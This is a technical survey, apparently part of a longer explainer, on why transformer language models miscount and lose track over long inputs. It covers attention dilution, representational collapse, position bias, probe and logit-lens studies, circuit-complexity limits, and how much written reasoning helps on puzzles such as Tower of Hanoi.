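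For large models, this bound is too weak to rule out accurate counting in texts of ordinary length. With 100,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.0028. Dividing by it multiplies the subtracted term by about 355, and raising H K₁ K₂ to the power of L can make the term much larger.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that counting errors grew with the vocabulary, though models with longer vectors could handle larger vocabularies before their accuracy fell. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed on longer ones. They also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. All four made larger errors on longer sequences, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Training probably accounts for much of this difference, since Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 had been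 trained on a lot of code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems. Attention also can't be the only cause of miscounting, because probes have recovered correct counts from inside models that gave wrong answers about short lists.

### Attention spreads out as the text grows

Finding a single item also gets harder in a longer text. Suppose the right item has a score 5 higher than each of the others. Its attention weight among n items is

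e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

where e⁵ is about 148:

| Number of items | Weight on the right item |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

The right item has the same advantage in every row, but the number of competitors grows. To keep a weight of 0.94 among 1,000 items, it would need an advantage of 9.7.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this happens whenever the scores stay within fixed limits, and that the scores always do so in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all the weights approach zero as n grows. In one experiment, they trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused clearly on the right item in sets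 of that size, but its attention spread out in larger ones.

How soon this matters depends on the gap δ. When Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap averaged 5.7 across its heads but ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. With a gap of 14.8, one item among 4,000 can get more than 99 percent of the weight. Some heads can therefore stay sharp over long texts, even though the theorem eventually applies to all of them. Veličković and colleagues propose making attention sharper by rescaling the scores while the model is in use.

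### Two long inputs with almost the same vector

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a text's last token is repeated once more, the model's final vectors for the original and the altered text become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, provided that the effect of the position encoding fades with distance. Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model has to give both versions the same answer. The paper calls this representational collapse.

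The collapse is complete if the input consists only of copies of one token, with no start token, and the network encodes position only in the attention scores. All the value vectors in the first layer are then the same vector v. Since the attention weights sum to one, a head's output at position n is

α₁v + α₂v + … + αₙv = v

This is true at every position and for any weights, so all positions have the same vector after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer. Such a model couldn't distinguish five copies from 500. A start token makes the two cases differ, but under equal attention its weight is only 1/(n + 1), which again shrinks as the copies accumulate.

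Barbero and colleagues measured this effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a string of 1s. At about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the final vector by an amount close to the limit of numerical precision. Varying the digits delayed this collapse. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

They also gave Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, a long row of ones ending in a single zero and asked for the last digit. At around 300 digits, it began to answer "one". A hint to check carefully helped significantly, so some of these errors can't come from a complete loss of information about the zero. When asked to add up a long series of ones, Gemini most often answered 100, which suggests it fell back on a likely number instead of counting.

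### Why early tokens have more influence

Gemini did better when the zero was at the start of the row. The causal mask helps explain this, because information from an early token has many more routes to the end of a text than information from a late one.

Consider four tokens, with each position attending equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the fourth position contains an equal share of all four tokens. In the second layer, it averages over four positions. All four already contain information from the first token, but only one contains information from the last. The influence of token j on the fourth position is now

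(1/4) × (1/j + … + 1/4)

The first two rows of this table show the effect:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two attention layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers with a residual stream | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a network made only of attention layers, without position encodings, the first token's influence approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. This doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference mainly by the residual stream. They describe a layer as

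R = (1 − λ)I + λA

A is the matrix of attention weights, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged, and λ is the share that comes from attention. In the last row of the table above, where λ = 0.5, the first and last tokens have the most influence and the middle tokens have the least. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens further increase the influence of tokens at the end.

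Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Their theory's average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. But they took the attention weights from trained models, so they can't separate the effect of the design from that of training. Barbero and colleagues suspect that training gives recent tokens their advantage, because nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

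### Attention sinks and repeated words

In many models, the first few tokens get very high attention weights whatever they mean. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) relates these "attention sinks" to the bias that the causal mask creates. The softmax function probably contributes too, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

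Wu and colleagues cite experiments that reduced attention sinks by replacing softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. Their own theorem is less direct evidence because it concerns influence accumulated over many layers, while a sink is a high weight within a single head.

Sinks may also contribute to the drift into unrelated text that occurs when a model is asked to repeat one word many times. As the copies accumulate, attention at the latest one averages over more identical values, so its vector becomes more like that of a token with nothing before it. If a network identifies the start of a text by such a vector, it could treat a late copy as the start and create a sink there, which might disrupt what it writes next. This is only a hypothesis, because the calculation shows why the vectors become similar but not that the similarity causes the drift. Representational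 collapse more directly explains why a model would miscount the copies it has written.

### Position effects since 2023

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of position effects, gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document containing the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document was at the beginning or end and much lower when it was in the middle, as *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts. The pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models, and also in models designed for long inputs.

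*Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* also describes an explanation based on training data. Under this explanation, training on text that requires recall from anywhere in the input combines with the causal mask to favour early tokens, while training on text that depends mostly on what came last favours recent ones. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) describes a remedy that estimates how much of the attention depends only on position and subtracts it. Models then used the middle of the input significantly better, so the information there had evidently still been accessible.

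Newer models don't all show the same pattern. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved passages. It moved only the passage with the answer and kept the others in the same order. In five of six combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was highest when the answer passage came early and didn't recover at the end. In the sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B partly favoured late positions.

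The effect also depends on the length of the input. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the advantage of early text is greatest when the relevant content is in the first half of the model's maximum input, while recent text has the advantage in longer inputs. It also cites work from 2025 in which position made little difference in practical search systems, where misleading passages can also end up in the favoured positions and cancel much of the benefit of putting the right passage there. None of these results cover the leading models of late 2026. The direction of the effect varies between model families, so older results can't reliably predict which part of a text a new model will underuse.

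## Where in the network is a correct count lost?

When Llama-3.2-1B counts ten apples as 8, its internal vectors still contain the correct number. Venkatesh tracked the model's top-ranked number through its 16 layers to find where the correct count is lost.

### Ten apples, layer by layer

Each "apple" is a single token, so tokenization doesn't explain the miscount. The probes that recovered the count used the vector at the end of the prompt, and their R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

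According to the logit lens, the number that the model favoured changed in layer 14:

| Point in the network | Favoured number |
|---|---|
| After layer 13 | 12 |
| After attention in layer 14 | 12 |
| After the MLP block in layer 14 | 8 |
| After layers 15 and 16 | 8 |

From layer 14 to the end, 10 was among the top five tokens but always ranked below 8. When the list had ten different words, the model answered correctly, and the MLP block in layer 16 produced the 10.

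The number that the layer-14 block overwrites was already wrong, although Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count. Before the block, the favoured number was 12 for every list tested, from 8 to 15 apples, and the block changed it to 8 each time. A probe could read the count from the vector, but the count apparently had no influence on which number was favoured.

Venkatesh also ablated the block:

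| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer without the block |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

Removing this block leaves the answer for ten apples at 8, so the block can't be the only source of the error. Removing it changes the answers for 12 and 15 apples, but never to the correct count.

The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 is a clearer case of overwriting. Given a list of ten apples, it answers 14. The favoured number is 10 after layers 24 and 25, and the MLP block in layer 26 changes it to 14. When Venkatesh replaced that block's output with its average over lists of different words, the answers for 9, 10, 11 and 12 apples became 9, 11, 11 and 13. However, the favoured number entering the block was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so it may have been right for ten partly by chance.

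### Commas, digits and a banana

The 3-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. Its layer-26 block raised the logit of 14 relative to that of 10 by 1.75 when the list used spaces, but lowered it by 4.13 when the list used commas. With commas, the smaller Llama still answered 8 for the apples, and it now miscounted ten different words as 14. Venkatesh's results conflict for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also answers 8. Commas correct its answer in one experiment, but no separator does in another.

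The model's answer also depends on which item is repeated. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X", but it counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly and answered 9 for ten 7s. Venkatesh suggests that the model has learned to associate lists of repeated words with a particular number. This would resemble the cipher errors, where the model gave a likely output instead of the one that the input supported.

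Two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, counted the ten apples correctly. When Venkatesh replaced an apple near the middle with "banana", the correct count was 9, but the 3B model answered 10 and the 7B model answered 8. In 10 of the 3B model's 36 layers, the banana received two to four times as much attention as an apple, so the model did distinguish it from the apples. The probes' R² in the last layer was 0.86 for the 3B model and 0.84 for the 7B model, lower than for either Llama model. A probe's accuracy in reading a count is evidently a poor guide to whether the model will output that count.

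### Letters in a word

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about counting letters. They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models gave the three answers about equally often.

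Probes at the end of the word recovered the count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even for words they weren't trained on. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, their accuracy stayed below 80 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. Some of the information was therefore lost between the two positions, which didn't happen with the apples.

The last layers then shifted probability towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads shifted about 9 percentage points of probability away from the correct count, its MLP block another 8, and the MLP block before it 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP block accounted for nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

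Datta and colleagues describe these components as suppressing the correct answer, but they measured the effect only on questions the model got wrong, where a wrong answer must outscore the correct one at some point in the network. A block that always favours "1" would appear to suppress the correct count when the answer is 2 or 3 and to support it when the answer is 1. Their activation patching gave some further evidence of suppression, mainly in one late attention head in Qwen. They found no head that specialised in carrying the letter count to the end of the prompt.

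### A count that the digit logits barely register

A correct count may fail to affect the output even if the last layers don't overwrite it. A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix, so the vector can encode the count without this changing the logits of the digits.

Suppose the final vector is (1, n), where n is the count, and the rows for "3" and "4" are (2, 0) and (1, 0). Their logits are then 2 and 1 whatever n is, although a probe can read n from the second coordinate. Different rows would solve the problem. If the row for digit k is (−k²/2, k), its logit is

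kn − k²/2

which is largest when k = n. For n = 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 get logits of 4, 4.5 and 4.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that real models resemble the first case. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B had to count animals of one kind in passages that also mentioned other animals. The passages varied in length, so a probe couldn't infer the count from length alone. Garcia compared the direction in which a probe found the count with the rows for the number tokens, using the absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. It averaged 0.016 for the count probe, 0.013 for random directions, and 0.115 for a probe that read the token the model was about to produce.

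Two other ways of finding the count direction gave cosines of 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random level, so the separation isn't complete. The logit lens also gave the right number for up to 42 percent of the passages, at layer 26.

Garcia argues that training moves a digit's row towards the vectors that usually come before that digit. Most digits in text belong to dates, numbered lists and the like, so counting has little influence on the rows. To test this, Garcia trained only the rows for 1 to 9 on sums such as "3+4=7". Their alignment with the count direction hardly changed, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5 to 18.0 percent. Training them on counting examples roughly tripled the alignment and raised accuracy to 51.5 percent.

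This account also fits the trace of Llama-3.2-1B, which favoured 12 whatever the list's length. If the count barely affects the digit logits, the model can answer wrongly without any block erasing the count. The trace of the larger Llama fits Venkatesh's account better, because the right number was ahead until layer 26. Garcia studied Qwen3, Mistral and Pythia models, so each explanation could be right for different networks.

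### Two repairs

Garcia tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B. One retrained the nine digit rows, which have 36,864 weights. The other used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Garcia applied LoRA to the query and value matrices of the attention heads. This correction had 7.67 million weights, about 0.1 percent of the model's size.

| | Best of the nine digits | Best of all tokens | Free generation |
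|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Corrected attention weights | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The first two columns show results for the next token only, while the last shows results when the model writes its answer. The 83.1 percent is an average over five training runs that mixed counting with addition. Three runs trained only on counting items scored between 94.5 and 97.0 percent.

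With the retrained digit rows, the model's accuracy in free generation was zero, mostly because it tends to begin with words such as "Let's see", which those rows don't affect. When Garcia allowed it to generate only digits, accuracy was 59.2 percent.

Format also had a large effect on the unchanged model. In free generation it scored from 0.1 to 38.8 percent, depending on the prompt and how many tokens it could write. It scored 88.7 percent on more naturally worded counting questions, so the very low baselines make this model look worse at counting than it is in ordinary use.

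After the attention correction, the logit lens at the last layer typically ranked the correct digit first, up from about 55,000th. Garcia concludes that attention had failed to pass the count on in a usable form. However, correcting only the MLP blocks reached 96.0 percent in a single run, compared with 63.5 percent for the attention correction in the same comparison. Training on counting examples can also teach a model to begin its answer with a digit. The successful repair shows that a small change is enough, but not that the count was lost in attention.

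### The same mistake in different models

If one late block or one misaligned direction caused most miscounts, different models should fail in similar ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* tested this by giving seven models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items, and the model had to reply with the number of items. There were 20 lists for each combination of length and item type, and the five item types included common words, rare words and random strings.

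The table compares each model's accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items with its accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15:

| Model | Advantage on even lengths | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40 points | A nearby even number |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39 points | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36 points | A nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 points | A nearby even number |
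| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 points | Too high |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 points | One of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | Too low |

Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5 percent of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. When given the first digit, "1", it assigned a probability of 89 percent to "2" as the second digit and 11 percent to "1".

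Every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the idea that more tokens make a list harder to count, although random strings may also be easier to tell apart.

When the models answered wrongly, probes for the true count scored 85 to 96 percent, while probes for the wrong number the model was about to give scored 40 to 76 percent. Some of the difference may arise because both kinds of probe fit a straight line, which suits a steadily rising count better than answers that jump between a few common numbers.

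The researchers then multiplied the output of a late MLP block by −0.5, which reverses its effect at half strength. This corrected 20 percent of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25 percent in the 14B model, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B. A late MLP block therefore seems to contribute much less to the error in Gemma, although both model families make the same visible mistake. The change isn't a practical fix even in Qwen, because over all the lists it corrected 84 of the 32B model's answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

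Qwen's base models already have the even-number habit, and instruction tuning strengthens it. On common words, the gap between even and odd lengths grew from 47 to 77 points in the 32B model. The researchers didn't find what in the training causes such habits. In a sample of 50,000 documents from OLMo's training mix, how often a number appeared didn't predict the model's accuracy on lists of eight or more items.

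### A count that the model uses successfully

Models can also keep a count and act on it correctly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. In one example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

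Attention heads in the first layer estimate the length of the current line from the number of tokens since the last line break. They start from about four characters per token and adjust for longer or shorter tokens. Five of these heads together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97.

The model represents the count as a position along a curve, or "manifold", that winds through six dimensions of the residual stream. On a straight line, 150 counts would either lie too close together or require very long vectors. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length.

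Other heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key matrices rotate the two curves so that a given count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Each head's response peaks at a different distance from the edge, and together the heads give a fairly precise estimate of the space left.

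Late in the network, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed by patching that the model uses the count. When they replaced the vector's component in the six dimensions with the average for another line length, the model changed its decision about breaking the line. Removing this component made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break.

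Line breaking is easier than counting apples, partly because the count can be approximate. Probes for it had a typical error of about five characters. The model also never has to turn the count into a digit, only choose between a word and a line break. This fits Garcia's suggestion that models store counts in directions that barely affect the digit logits. Fixed-width text is also common in training data, so models get a lot of training on this task.

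Gurnee and colleagues found that some character sequences disrupt the count, an effect they compare to visual illusions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking tests on open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does on them.

### Larger models and longer lists

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models in these studies are open ones, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The lists were also short. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, tested 126 model variants, including commercial ones, on much longer rows of a repeated letter. They called their measure Stable Counting Capacity. For a target length L, a model counted 16 rows whose lengths were within 20 percent of L. It passed if

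average of |answer − true count| / L < 0.05

and then moved on to longer rows.

Under this rule, a model passes at a length of 100 even if it is wrong by four on average. The revised paper, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), instead defines capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity among 205 models was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The median model stopped counting reliably after using 0.045 percent of the text length it can accept.

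Accuracy typically fell from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range of counts about one tenth as long as the capacity. Format also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did.

Some wrong answers preserved part of the count. Of the 47 errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made on counts beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to write the answer in words, so it didn't lose the hundred while writing the final digits, though it could have lost it in its reasoning text.

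In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on didn't change the median capacity but used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that a model can't match a running total to a place in the row because all the items look the same. Lists of different words don't have this problem. In the study with 1,300 prompts, accuracy rose to at least 97 percent when three of the models listed the items before answering.

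Dai and Fan also probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Within each model's capacity, a probe in an early layer gave the exact count 69 to 96 percent of the time. Beyond that capacity, no probe gave the exact count. The early-layer reading still rose with the true count, usually at a third to half of its rate within capacity, while the last-layer reading fell. Dai and Fan's first paper had reported that the count signal in Gemma 3 27B disappeared at about 27 items, the length where the model's answers failed. The newer result is less extreme, but both limit the readout explanation. In long rows, the later layers can't simply be discarding an exact count, because the probes don't find one in the early layers.

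Changing the count that a probe could read at the end of the prompt almost never changed the answer, but shifting it at every item position in the middle layers did so in three of the six models. Dai and Fan also replaced the vectors of a row's last eight to twelve items with those from a row of another length, then added more items. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b continued counting exactly from the other row's total in 10 of 13 cases, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 7 of 18.

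These models seem to build up the count across the items and read it from there, so the count that probes find at the end of the prompt may be partly a by-product that the answer doesn't depend on. Most of the evidence for readout failure in the smaller models comes from probes at that position.

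## What can a transformer not compute in one pass, and how far does written reasoning help?

When probes find no exact count of the letters in a long row, the network may never have computed one. Too few layers is probably not the reason, because a single attention layer can in principle count. But the number of layers does matter for tasks in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

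Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below. A 24-layer model therefore performs 24 rounds of attention and MLP processing before it outputs a token, whether the prompt has ten words or 100,000. A longer prompt adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but no layers.

A network can sometimes do in one round what would otherwise take many steps. For example, it can find the parity of 100 bits by counting the 1s. Researchers compare transformers with circuits to find out which problems have no such shortcut.

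### Circuits with a fixed number of levels

A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. Each threshold gate has a fixed number k and one of two rules: output 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, or output 1 if at most k are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

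Parity is in TC⁰. For five bits, the first level needs five gates, which test whether at least one, two, three, four or five of the bits are 1. With three 1s, their outputs are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second level alternately adds and subtracts them, giving 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the count is odd. With four 1s the result is 0. (To subtract with threshold gates, the circuit replaces "at least two" and "at least four" with their opposites.)

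*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The theorem assumes that each number in the network has O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens, and that the MLP blocks need little memory. For 100,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 17 bits, enough to identify any position in the text. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter once the text is long enough. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program assumed infinite precision.

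The theorem holds because a layer only does arithmetic on short numbers. Its largest operation is attention's sum over all n positions, and threshold circuits can add n short numbers in a fixed number of levels. With a fixed number of layers, the total number of levels is also fixed. Processing positions in parallel makes transformers fast to train, but it also limits what they can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

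### Tracking shuffled objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them, then another two, and so on. The task is to say where each cup ends up.

This problem belongs to the class NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a number of levels that can grow in proportion to log n. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a TC⁰ circuit could track them, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-size numbers can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. The argument needs at least five objects because TC⁰ circuits can track three or four.

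The limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs. Liu and colleagues' method, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, needs ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A model with several dozen layers may therefore have enough depth for any sequence a user is likely to type, and the theorem wouldn't explain why such a model lost track after 30 swaps.

The theorem also does not explain the failures on four-digit multiplication, which a two-layer network learned with better supervision, or on recalling two facts in a row, which takes only two steps.

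### Parity is possible but hard to learn

Researchers often say that transformers can't compute parity, usually citing a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn. One of Hahn's results concerns hard attention, where a head attends only to the highest-scoring position. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) explains that hard-attention models fall within AC⁰, a class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity, so this limit is unconditional. But real models use soft attention, which averages over many positions.

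Hahn showed that with soft attention, changing one of n tokens changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n, if the network can't magnify small differences without limit. Parity changes whenever any single bit does, but in a string of 10,000 bits, changing a 0 to a 1 may raise a head's average only from 0.5000 to 0.5001. As the string grows, the logits for "odd" and "even" get closer together, and the loss approaches ln 2 (about 0.69), the same as for guessing.

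A model with almost equal logits can still be right every time, because greedy decoding picks the highest logit, however small its lead. So the result limits how confident a network can be, rather than what it can compute. David Chiang and Peter Cholak later showed that layer normalization, which rescales vectors, can restore that confidence. In 2024, Hahn and Mark Rofin attributed the difficulty to training. Weights that make the output depend on every bit have to be so exact that small changes ruin them, so training is unlikely to settle on them.

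### Which limits have researchers proved?

Most of the limits that follow from the TC⁰ theorem depend on conjectures about complexity classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

| Problem | One pass is not enough if |
|---|---|
| Track five shuffled objects | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Check a set of if–then rules for contradictions | TC⁰ ≠ P |
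| Decide whether a logical formula can be true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix | Proved |

The permanent is the determinant without the minus signs, so for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad + bc. Merrill and Sabharwal originally listed the limit on computing it as conditional too. They noted that Eric Allender had proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a stricter version of TC⁰, in which a very fast program must be able to describe the circuit for every input length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) then proved that transformers fall within that stricter version. Together, the two results show unconditionally that transformers cannot compute the permanent in one pass, though few users will ever ask them to.

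AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but the results reported so far don't separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. The algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, and none of the limits in the table depended on the hypothesis.

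The proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP seem more relevant, because they concern the permanent. They rule out polynomial-size circuits built from addition and multiplication (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Threshold circuits work on individual bits, so the result doesn't carry over to them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that P versus NP was still open on 3 December (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

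The known lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak. A circuit with d levels needs at least about n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires to compute the parity of n bits. With four levels this is n^1.03, barely more than one wire per bit. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC⁰ from NC¹ if it held for a hardest problem in NC¹ with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41. As of August 2026, nobody had published an improvement on 2.41. That month, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* that certain functions need nearly n³ wires in circuits with two levels, but TC⁰ allows any fixed number of levels and as many wires as any fixed power of n.

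### Writing down every swap

A model that writes out intermediate steps doesn't have to fit the whole calculation into one pass. Take five objects, A to E, and five swaps:

| Swap positions | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 4 | D B E C A |

To answer immediately, the model has to combine all five swaps within its layers. It could apply one swap per layer, or combine them in pairs over three rounds. In the first round, the first two swaps combine to turn ABC into BCA, and the next two to exchange positions 1 and 4 and positions 3 and 5. The second round joins these two results, and the third adds the last swap.

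If the model writes each arrangement, every new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. To write the letter for position 4 in the last line, the model checks whether the swap involves position 4, finds that it exchanges with position 2, and copies the C from there. The work per letter stays the same however many swaps there are, because each letter it writes brings another pass through all the layers. The passes are connected by very little information, however. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the text has to contain whatever the next step needs. (Later passes can also attend to vectors from earlier ones, but only at layers below their own.)

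The 2022 theorem excludes models that read their own output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), the same two researchers related the number of written steps to the problems a transformer can solve:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but nothing that needs more than about log n bits of working memory |
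| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, including tracking five objects |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume a slightly generalised form of layer normalization. With enough steps, the written text can serve as a computer's memory, where each new token records one change.

The number of written steps a task needs also depends on the architecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* proves a lower bound on that number for transformers with standard attention, and shows that a model mixing attention with layers that keep a running state can use fewer steps. The proof for the mixed model covers only a restricted kind of attention.

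All these theorems are about expressivity, so they don't show that a trained model will carry out a thousand steps without a slip.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles, increasing the puzzles' size until the models failed.

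On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

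Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections to the study by Shojaee and colleagues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most clearly correct objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from their revised paper and pointed out that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

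Another objection is that long answers might not fit in the model's output. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen therefore suggests that models stop early to keep answers short, and cites outputs that mention avoiding excessive length. That may explain some incomplete answers, but it doesn't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 40.

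Lawsen also asked models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. The program is a textbook example, so this shows that the models knew the method. Their difficulty was in carrying it out, which fits the finding that supplying the algorithm made no difference.

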